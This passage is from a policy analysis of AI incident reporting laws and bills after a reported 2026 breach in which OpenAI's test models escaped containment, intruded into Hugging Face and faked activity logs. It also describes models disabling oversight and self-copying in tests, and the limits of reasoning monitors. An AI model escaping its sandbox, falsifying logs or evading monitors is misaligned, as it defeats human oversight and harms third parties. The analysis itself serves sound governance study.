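That is about 21 cases per million logs. With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 62 per million, and other developers may have higher or lower rates. Even at 62 per million, a company that ran a million such tests a year would report about 60 cases. A duty to report only the cases where a model enters outside systems without permission therefore looks manageable, but a duty to report every test in which a model cheats might not be.

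The three Anthropic cases fall outside SB 53 more clearly than the OpenAI breach does, because a model that mistakes the whole event for an exercise is not deceiving its developer. Mission Local says the law also did not cover cases at Meta and an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of these events from journalists or from companies that chose to disclose them.

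This makes the law less useful for its own purpose as well as for the breach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks so that later policy doesn't have to rest on guesses. Some of its writers worked on the expert report behind the law, and they still conclude that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents is due in January 2027. If developers follow the state's reading, the summary will leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026, and a legislator who relied on it could conclude that little had gone wrong.

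### Coding 480 incidents by keyword

One breach can't show whether rules on AI failures usually miss them, so some researchers have tried to test the rules against many incidents at once. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. They kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out cases of malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. A program then searched each incident's reports for evidence that organisations had followed nine provisions:

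- two from the EU AI Act, on monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents;
- five from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, a voluntary guide;
- two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The program labelled each incident compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence for a judgement.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, monitoring after sale | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
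| EU AI Act, reporting of serious incidents | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which it applied |
| NIST, continuous monitoring | Present in 9.4% |
| NIST, withdrawal of a system | Some recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% |
| GDPR | Too little evidence to judge 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which it applied |

Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that organisations usually act after harm becomes public, often by withdrawing a system, and seldom have monitoring in place beforehand. This is plausible, but the figures don't measure how often anyone broke a rule. The NIST framework is voluntary, so nobody can violate it in the legal sense. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, after many of the incidents, and the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems and have not yet taken effect.

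A lack of public evidence is also a poor sign that a company failed to comply. Companies report serious incidents to regulators, not newspapers, so a company could comply fully and leave no trace in the database. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this and treat missing public documents as a failure of public accountability in its own right. That standard is defensible, but it differs from the legal one. They have also not yet compared the program's labels with those of legal experts, so its error rate is unknown.

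Organisations detected only 24 of the study's 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of those 24, 21 (87.5%) counted as at least partly compliant with the EU monitoring rule, compared with about 24 of the 456 incidents (5.3%) that outsiders discovered.

Much of that gap comes from the coding, because the program judged compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident was detected. A company that found its own failure had therefore already met part of the test. A statistical test shows that the difference is very unlikely to be chance, as one would expect when the two measurements overlap. Companies that quietly detect and fix failures also seldom appear in a public archive. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automatic monitors reported most of the rest. The 5% figure therefore probably reflects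 what reaches the database more than what companies notice.

Another of the study's headline figures is that 99.6% of incidents show no evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, but the GDPR article on these assessments is missing from its table of nine provisions. The study also covers only systems in use, so its method would need different provisions to examine a breach like OpenAI's, which began in a laboratory.

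### Ten incidents and an escalation framework

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer cases and relies more on judgement. It proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on rules for epidemics, finance and nuclear safety. An assessor applies them in order. The first two exclude events that AI did not cause or that fall outside the scope. Another calls for immediate escalation if a model has helped with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has taken a model's weights, or the developer has lost control, even if no one has yet been harmed. Under later criteria, the assessor groups related incidents, grades the harm, checks whether it crosses borders or is irreversible, and looks for near misses.

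They then applied the criteria to ten cases and varied the facts to see when the result changed. Five cases qualified for escalation, including a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and the large number of sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent. Two received the lower grade of "alert", and three required no response. One of those three was an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

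The Grok case shows why it matters whether related incidents are grouped. Users produced about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. An assessor who graded each image separately might have rated the harm as moderate, but together the images reached the severity that triggers escalation. California's law counts the damage from "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding up related ones. Financial firms in the EU, by contrast, must combine computer failures that share a root cause.

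Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead officials to miss incidents:

- The rules wait for confirmed harm even where the danger calls for action first, as when someone steals a model's weights.
- They assess incidents individually and miss harm that accumulates.
- They use legal terms that developers cannot easily test against their data, such as a breach of fundamental rights, or numbers so high that serious events fall short of them.
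- They look for an event with a beginning and an end, although some harm, such as a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users, continues at a low level for months.

The OpenAI breach is an almost exact example of the first of these, although the study assessed the law as it stood in April 2026. The study's criteria would probably have classed the breach as needing escalation, because loss of developer control is enough to meet them. This is some evidence that a trigger can be usable without requiring harm, but it comes from applying the criteria to one case after the fact.

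Ten cases chosen to cover different dangers cannot show how often a rule would miss an incident in practice. The same team wrote the criteria, picked the cases and judged the results, and they say other assessors might decide some points differently. The number of false alarms also matters, because a rule that escalated everything would catch every serious incident but be useless. That number is unknown because the team did not run the criteria on a large sample of ordinary failures.

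The study is less direct evidence about the statutes because its walkthroughs test its own criteria, while its findings on the law come from reading the text. The study wrongly describes California's category on stolen weights as including property damage. The enacted definition requires death or bodily injury, so the gap is slightly wider than the study reports.

### Whether a report would have prevented the breach

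Both studies, like the exercise with the four categories, compare a rule's wording with the facts of an event. They can therefore test coverage, stage and trigger, but not whether a report would have changed the outcome. That depends on what companies and officials would have done with the information.

The dates of the OpenAI breach give some idea of how much depends on the deadline. Suppose California's law had no harm condition and the clock had started on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its security incident. The state's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, more than a week after the models entered Hugging Face. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws would have fallen on 8 July, two days before the models gained access to the first accounts. If the clock had started in late May, when a team first noticed the unauthorised internet access, even the 15-day deadline would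 have passed about a month before the intrusion. But the company did not yet understand what it was seeing, so it might not have thought it had discovered anything reportable.

A timely report might still have changed little. On 8 July OpenAI was resuming its tests and thought it had fixed the problem, so it would probably have said so in its report. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review such reports and lets it pass them to other parts of the government. The law does not let the office stop a test, and it has no provision for warning a company such as Hugging Face that another developer's models might reach its systems.

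Closer monitoring inside OpenAI had a better chance of preventing the breach. The company already had automatic monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the breach, and a monitor does better on a case used to improve it.

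Küsters doubts that such monitors can pick out the important signals among millions of test runs. In a hypothetical example, 20 runs in a million involve serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 19 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The security team then receives about 10,000 alerts, of which roughly one in 500 is real. In July, OpenAI's staff acted on signals from the company's computer systems, not from the models' reasoning. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risks of internal use and to keep to that description, but it lets the company decide which tests to monitor and how quickly somebody must respond to an alert.

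## Proposals and laws that followed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the breach on 21 July 2026, and two days later members of Congress announced two bills that they linked to it. By early October, legislators in Washington and Sacramento and White House officials had proposed, revived or adopted eight measures. At least five of them had existed in some form before the breach became public.

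| Measure | Earliest dated text | Progress after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Early 2025 | Signed in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | Sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Longer draft of 2 June 2026 | Introduced on 23 July, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft of 13 July 2026 | Announced on 23 July, not passed |
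| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September 2026 | Not passed |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | 1 October 2026 | Not passed |

This supports the prediction that measures passed or proposed after a crisis come mostly from existing drafts. The three newest measures may also draw on older material that nobody has traced.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

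The bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced would require a working off switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use. It has a revenue threshold of $500 million and covers only systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices.

The bill's $100 million threshold is now close to California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to reach 10^26, which would cost $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the price fell to $1, the same model would cost $69 million and the bill would no longer cover it, though California's law still would. The bill would stop covering older models that may still be dangerous, unless officials changed the definition in the yearly update it requires.

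In the U.S. House of Representatives draft, four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

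Only the category for deaths and damage requires harm, and its thresholds are far below those in the state laws. A company would have 15 days to report an incident. An order from the Secretary would also require it to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. The penalty for breaking the bill's other rules could reach $2 million a day, a tenth of the maximum for defying an order.

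The bill would probably not have applied to the July breach, because it excludes red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and "other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. Supporters could argue that the exclusion ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could reasonably rely on that phrase. Coverage is also uncertain because the more capable model was a prototype with no customers, and on one reading the bill covers a system only if the company sells that particular system.

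If the bill did apply, the breach would easily meet its trigger, because the models pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and faked some of their activity logs. But a shutdown order would have come too late. The Secretary may act only after finding that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI didn't connect its models with the intrusion until about a week after they had entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also seems to have had a working off switch, since it deactivated the prototype on its own once it understood what had happened.

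Congressman Ted Lieu announced the bill as an answer to two incidents, the breach and the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic in June. The bill fits the June case no better than the breach. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass by probing Fable 5's safeguards, which sounds like red-teaming, and the model was following a user's instructions, not a goal of its own. Both incidents thus came out of tests, which the bill excludes. Some exclusion makes sense, because companies deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every success would discourage that research. The bill could have avoided this problem and still covered the breach by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

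The bill is much better suited to its intended risk, a widely used model that resists its operators. The supporters quoted in Lieu's announcement mostly argue from that risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. But an off switch works only on machines that the company controls, so it can't stop a copy that a model has made of itself elsewhere or one that a thief has stolen.

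Lieu's announcement also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The figure does not show whether voters think it would have prevented the breach.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argues that a kill switch addresses the problem as OpenAI described it, a machine that is too powerful. In her account, the company had turned off its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed a third party to harm. She adds that its story of models clever enough to escape also advertised them shortly before an expected stock market listing. She would prefer mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that regulation is hard to replace once people have adapted to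 it, as with cookie notices on websites.

Klonick's remedies fit the breach better than the kill switch does on all four questions. Her explanation of why legislators chose the kill switch is less convincing. The draft bill predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, so the company's story can't have shaped it, though it may have drawn attention to the bill. She also wrote before the August findings, which make the models' conduct harder to dismiss. The models regained internet access even after OpenAI rebuilt the server following the first failure. Better containment was necessary, but ordinary security standards might not have been enough.

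In Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school warns that companies may hide weaknesses if they fear that a report will lead to punishment or an unwarranted shutdown. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty, but companies would still report to the department that can order a shutdown.

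The bill also depends heavily on the cyber agency CISA, which would have 90 days to issue the main rules. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. The kill-switch rule would cover far fewer companies than CISA's unfinished reporting rule for critical infrastructure, but the 90-day deadline still looks unrealistic.

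### The FRONTIER Act and the June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew the FRONTIER Act from a much longer text, the Great American AI Act. They released a draft of the longer act on 4 June and invited comments before formal introduction (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced its core on frontier models as a separate bill, leaving out subjects such as workforce training. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describe the June draft, and several of its provisions changed before the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

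| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Probable source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours from reasonable belief | New York and Illinois laws |
| Developers covered | Only those with enough revenue | All above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger ones | Comments on the draft |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model | The June export controls |
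| Limits on state law | Three years, for rules on AI development generally | No expiry, but only for transparency, audits and incident reporting | Comments and negotiation |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Left out | Unclear |

The sources in the last column are inferences, but the dates make the breach an unlikely explanation for the changes. The file name of the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), includes the date 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role. The summary already lists loss of control as a reportable incident and describes the emergency orders in full. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, dates the bill's introduction to 21 July, although the official record gives 23 July.

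The bill numbers its definitions but elsewhere cites them by letter, and each letter matches the definition's place in the list, so that "t" refers to the twentieth. An earlier version must therefore have had the same list in the same order, including "imminent catastrophic risk", the term on which the emergency orders depend. The drafters could have been reacting to Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July, which described an autonomous intruder without naming its developer, but five days is a short time to write a procedure with hearings, expiry dates and court review.

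The emergency section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) seems largely to respond to the complaints about procedure that followed the June export controls. It would require the Commerce Secretary to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. An order could restrict use by particular categories of people, or apply only while specified safeguards were missing, which is close to what officials seem to have wanted in June. No other federal authority could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

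In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters credits the changes to comments from researchers, experts and civil society groups, while Representative Erin Houchin cites the breach as a reason to pass the bill. The breach probably explains some of the sponsors' urgency, and perhaps their decision to introduce the frontier section alone.

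The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wrote most of it without the breach in mind, but it fits the breach much better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents. The bill copies the state laws' four categories of incident but drops the condition of death or injury from two of them, so any theft of weights or loss of control would count. California's bill treated theft that way until legislators narrowed it in 2025, so the idea was at least a year old. The breach would qualify as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define the phrase and companies could dispute whether brief lapses count.

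The bill also covers internal use, the stage at which the breach occurred. It repeats California's requirement that large developers send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate, including those for internal use. Illinois's auditors, by contrast, will check only whether a company follows its own framework.

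The bill's best chance of preventing the breach would have been its assessments. An assessor who examined OpenAI's test environments in the spring would have had a real chance of finding the weak monitoring, but only by choosing to look there. A report would have helped less. Officials could have ordered a new assessment in response, but hardly within the few days before the intrusion, and the bill does not require them to warn another company. They could not have issued an emergency order, because the breach was far below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is the same as in the state laws.

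A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors, but the bill provides no budget for the post. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes this its main criticism. The bill also drops the whistleblower protections. A member of the public could report an incident confidentially, but the bill would not protect an employee who did so from dismissal. This matters because employees may be the first to notice a problem, as at OpenAI, where a team noticed the models' messages in May, well before the company's leaders understood them.

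The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act also conflict. If Congress passed both unchanged, a developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only the Commerce Secretary may restrict a model because of a catastrophic risk.

### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. As Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the bill would give the standards agency NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The standards would cover keeping an up-to-date inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

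Despite its name, the bill mainly addresses a different problem from the breach. An inventory helps a company find its own agents, but Hugging Face's intruder belonged to someone else. The tamper-proof logs fit better, because OpenAI's models had faked some of their logs. However, OpenAI was testing models, not deploying agents in its business, and could have ignored a voluntary standard. Backers include the security company Palo Alto Networks and the network company Infoblox, which could well sell products that help customers meet the standards. These backers look like the beginnings of what Béland and Howlett describe, a network that promotes a particular tool.

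The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would make deployment conditional on federal testing, is the closest thing to a licence before Congress. In September 2026 the senators pressed for a vote and wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about what such systems can do (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their reasoning resembles the case for the 2014 pause on risky virus research. The breach is evidence that these models can do serious damage, which strengthens the argument for testing them before release, whether or not testing would have stopped this intrusion.

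The bill probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI never intended to release its prototype, so the ban on deployment would not have affected it. Government testing might even increase the risk of escapes, because OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation of their hacking skill, and compulsory testing would mean more such evaluations. The bill needs rules on containment as much as rules on testing.

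On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill closely fits the breach on coverage, stage and trigger, since it covers developers and concerns the act of hacking. Existing American computer-crime law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended one. Whether liability prevents anything depends on how much a company expects to pay. Hugging Face's losses were limited, so damages alone would deter companies less than criminal penalties would. Laseter's warning also applies, because a company that discovers an unnoticed intrusion by its own model would have more reason to keep quiet.

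Hawley is also investigating the breach. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, with answers due by 1 October. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes the questions as part of a Senate subcommittee's inquiry. Legislators could have tested their bills against the answers if they had waited for them.

### California's new laws and the White House accord

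Only California turned any of these measures into law. Governor Newsom's office announced on 9 September that he had signed SB 813 and AB 1405, both introduced in early 2025. LaCasse explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent verification organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers.

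Neither law would have affected the breach. SB 813 concerns models that companies release, and the prototype was never going to be released. AB 1405 regulates auditors, but no California law requires frontier developers to hire one, because legislators dropped that requirement from SB 53. Neither law requires a kill switch, as LaCasse points out, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

The two laws fit their intended risk reasonably well. An audit is of little use if the auditor is incompetent or, as critics said of Enron's accountants, dependent on the company, and a register lets the state exclude such firms. If another law later requires audits, auditors may already be available. However, the register opens up to a year after Illinois's first compulsory audits, too late to help choose the first auditors.

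Federal changes came through voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

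The accord fits the breach well in coverage and stage, because it covers OpenAI and addresses internal controls, which is where OpenAI failed. It also works faster than any statute, since the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. But the companies will hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. Nothing compels a company to stay in the accord or to act on an auditor's findings, and a president can drop the accord as easily as he adopted it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which also had no statute behind it, lasted three years.

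Outsiders may struggle to judge whether the promises are working. The White House had already shared an outline of its voluntary security framework with a few companies in August without publishing the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it.

### OpenAI's call to act and the stalled Senate talks

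In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. LaCasse cites people with knowledge of the negotiations who said his resignation was the main reason Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune began new talks on a bipartisan safety bill. Congress was already discussing AI because of the Hugging Face breach, but the talks followed a warning about a danger that had not materialised. The senators released no text, so it is not possible to tell whether the bill would have fitted the breach or the resignation.

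OpenAI joined the campaign on 9 September. Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned and called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". The company promised to support serious proposals even if it would have written them differently, and argued that waiting had become the greater risk.

This is the argument for passing the ready measure in the toy comparison, and its strength depends on how much harm lock-in would do. Lehane expects Congress to strengthen the rules later. Klonick thinks a poor rule is much harder to remove than to avoid. The FRONTIER Act would make her worry more serious, because it would indefinitely stop states from adding duties in the areas it covers. Illinois restored the audit that California had dropped, but no state could make a similar correction under the bill.

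Klonick's article came out before OpenAI's statement, but its complaint that a company's account of danger can steer regulators applies directly to the statement. A company that supports a law early can influence what the law requires of it. Lehane writes that OpenAI is "working to define which incidents should be covered" by federal reporting rules. Such definitions matter a great deal, as the narrowing of California's in 2025 showed. Regulators should hear OpenAI's evidence because it knows more than almost anyone about how such failures happen, but that knowledge is a poor reason to let it decide which incidents the rules cover.

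The statement also proposes a rule that would bind OpenAI itself. If a developer's models bypassed an organisation's security controls without permission during development or evaluation, and materially accessed or damaged protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. These conditions match the breach almost exactly and do not require injury. The rule would have changed little in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role within about two days of discovering it, but it would matter for intrusions that a company preferred not to disclose. Much would depend on how developers interpreted "materially", since they would be the first to apply it.

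Support from the best-known AI company did not get Congress to act. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess that ran past the November election, and that President Trump dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Senator John Kennedy tried a narrower version of the kill switch, which companies would control and the government could not order them to use. He told Semafor that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably before the new year (Everett and Gold (2026), *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar said their own talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

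Unlike the Enron scandal, the breach had not discredited the opponents of regulation. OpenAI's support for regulation removed one likely opponent, but the Speaker and the president could still delay legislation. The breach had also injured nobody and cost little, so reluctant legislators faced limited pressure from voters to act.

By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. Lieu, whom House Democrats had chosen as their next caucus chair, was still asking for shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

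## Drafting methods meant to keep a measure adjustable

People who draft a measure before a crisis can't choose the crisis, but they can make the measure easier to correct afterwards. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* describes an evidence dilemma, in which regulating too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work and regulating too late leaves society exposed. Provisions for correcting a measure reduce the harm of regulating too early.

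The toy comparison in the second section shows roughly how reliable the repair must be. In that comparison, passing a ready measure was better than waiting only if *L*, the cost of locking in a misfit, was below about 53. Suppose the law can correct itself in a way that removes this cost part of the time. If *L* is 60, passing the ready measure is better when the correction works more than one time in nine. If *L* is 100, the correction has to work nearly half the time.

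### Triggers based on what a report would reveal

Arnold and Llerena propose that a reporting duty should depend on how much a report would change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Their candidates for reporting are unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report. They support a broad trigger for reports that take little effort to write, and narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures.

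A trigger based on "unexpected" conduct suits an unforeseen crisis because it does not describe one in advance, but the word is hard to apply. KQED describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. Only that last step was unexpected, since the test called for the escape. The Hugging Face breach is less clear. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen once models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they used. A company could therefore argue that it had expected such an escape for years. Drafters can avoid that argument by making the trigger depend on whether anyone had authorised the conduct.

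The usual objection is that a broad trigger would overwhelm officials with reports. A less obvious one is that a duty to report faults discourages companies from looking for them. Anthropic found its three cases of models entering real systems by searching 141,000 logs that no law required it to search. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company benefits from doing a poor one or none. They suggest setting minimum standards and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports.

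The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53 with basing its rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements but a weaker one against wider reporting, because officials need reports to find out which risks are real.

### Details left to an agency

A legislature can state a law's purpose and let an agency define the terms later. Arnold and Llerena favour this partly because the list of reportable events should shrink as well as grow. Once officials understand a kind of failure, further reports of it teach them little. The method worked for the pipeline rules, which the TSA rewrote within a year, but it has stalled under CIRCIA, which still has no final rule.

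According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of the developers the bill covered. The final law mostly dropped this delegation, and the Department of Technology only advises the legislature.

Drafters can limit the damage from a stalled rulemaking by writing into the statute a definition that applies until the agency replaces it. Congress set a harsh default in 1984, when it banned land disposal of untreated hazardous waste after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. The agency issued the last group of standards on the final deadline, 8 May 1990. This method works only if regulated companies want to escape the default. If California kept its present definition of a critical safety incident as the default, companies that liked it would have an incentive to prolong the rulemaking.

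### Expiry dates and reviews

Romano, the critic of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, later argued that Congress should put expiry dates on financial laws it passes in a crisis. Legislators know least about the causes when they act, and afterwards a law's supporters need only block its repeal to keep it. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider the law when they know more. The law professor John Coffee objected that the industry stays attentive after the public loses interest, so an expiry date gives companies a second chance to defeat the rules.

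The PATRIOT Act supports parts of both arguments. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 permanent in March 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate never agreed on a final bill. The expiration dates forced Congress to debate the powers, but neither the renewals nor the lapse shows that Congress had measured how well they worked. The cybersecurity sharing law has lapsed twice for reasons that had little to do with its performance.

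SB 53 has no expiry date, but it is reviewed yearly, and a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, however, the department's advice in that review concerns which developers the law should cover. The advice need not address the definition of an incident, in which the Hugging Face breach exposed a fault. The state's separate yearly summary of incidents will cover only those reported to it, and Johnson (2025) notes that it will not identify the models.

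A better review clause would require the Office of Emergency Services to list the incidents that it learned of from the news or company announcements but that nobody had to report, and to name the reporting condition each one failed to meet. The 2026 list would include the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases, and one official could compile it from public sources in a few days.

### An investigator with legal powers

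The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) but had no statute behind it and no power to demand evidence. The NTSB can't write rules or fine anyone, and American law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from cooperating. The Transportation Department must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, though it may refuse them.

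The crash of TWA Flight 800 in July 1996 shows what such a body adds. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people, and many suspected a bomb. Within three months Congress had funded bomb-detection machines at airports. These addressed a real danger, but not the cause of the crash. In August 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably after an electrical short circuit. Its investigation led regulators to require protection against such explosions in 2008, 12 years after the crash.

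An AI investigator would have to work much faster, because a developer may retire a model within months. The air-safety board usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month. On that schedule, a first account of the Hugging Face breach would have appeared around 20 August 2026, before legislators introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act or the Hawley–Murphy liability bill. It could have answered questions that Arnold and Llerena list, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressures the task put on the models, and whether similar incidents had happened before. An investigator with subpoena power could also have demanded the records from May, which fell outside the period METR and Redwood Research examined.

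### Powers that wait for a trigger

Chatham House recommends that governments prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under stated conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and contact their foreign counterparts, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

Enacting a dormant power in advance saves time, but its trigger still has to fit an event nobody has seen. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are one such power, and the Hugging Face breach fell far below their threshold. If a trigger is based on a model's abilities, a test can set it off before anyone is harmed. Many developers' safety policies already include such triggers, committing them to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability.

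In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose that Chinese regulators make frontier safety policies compulsory. China's emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and they argue that company policies could supply much of the first two phases. An existing Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt a model's development or release. Under the EU's code of practice for large models, developers should define at least one level of ability that no current model has reached and estimate when they will pass the highest level, so that officials can plan.

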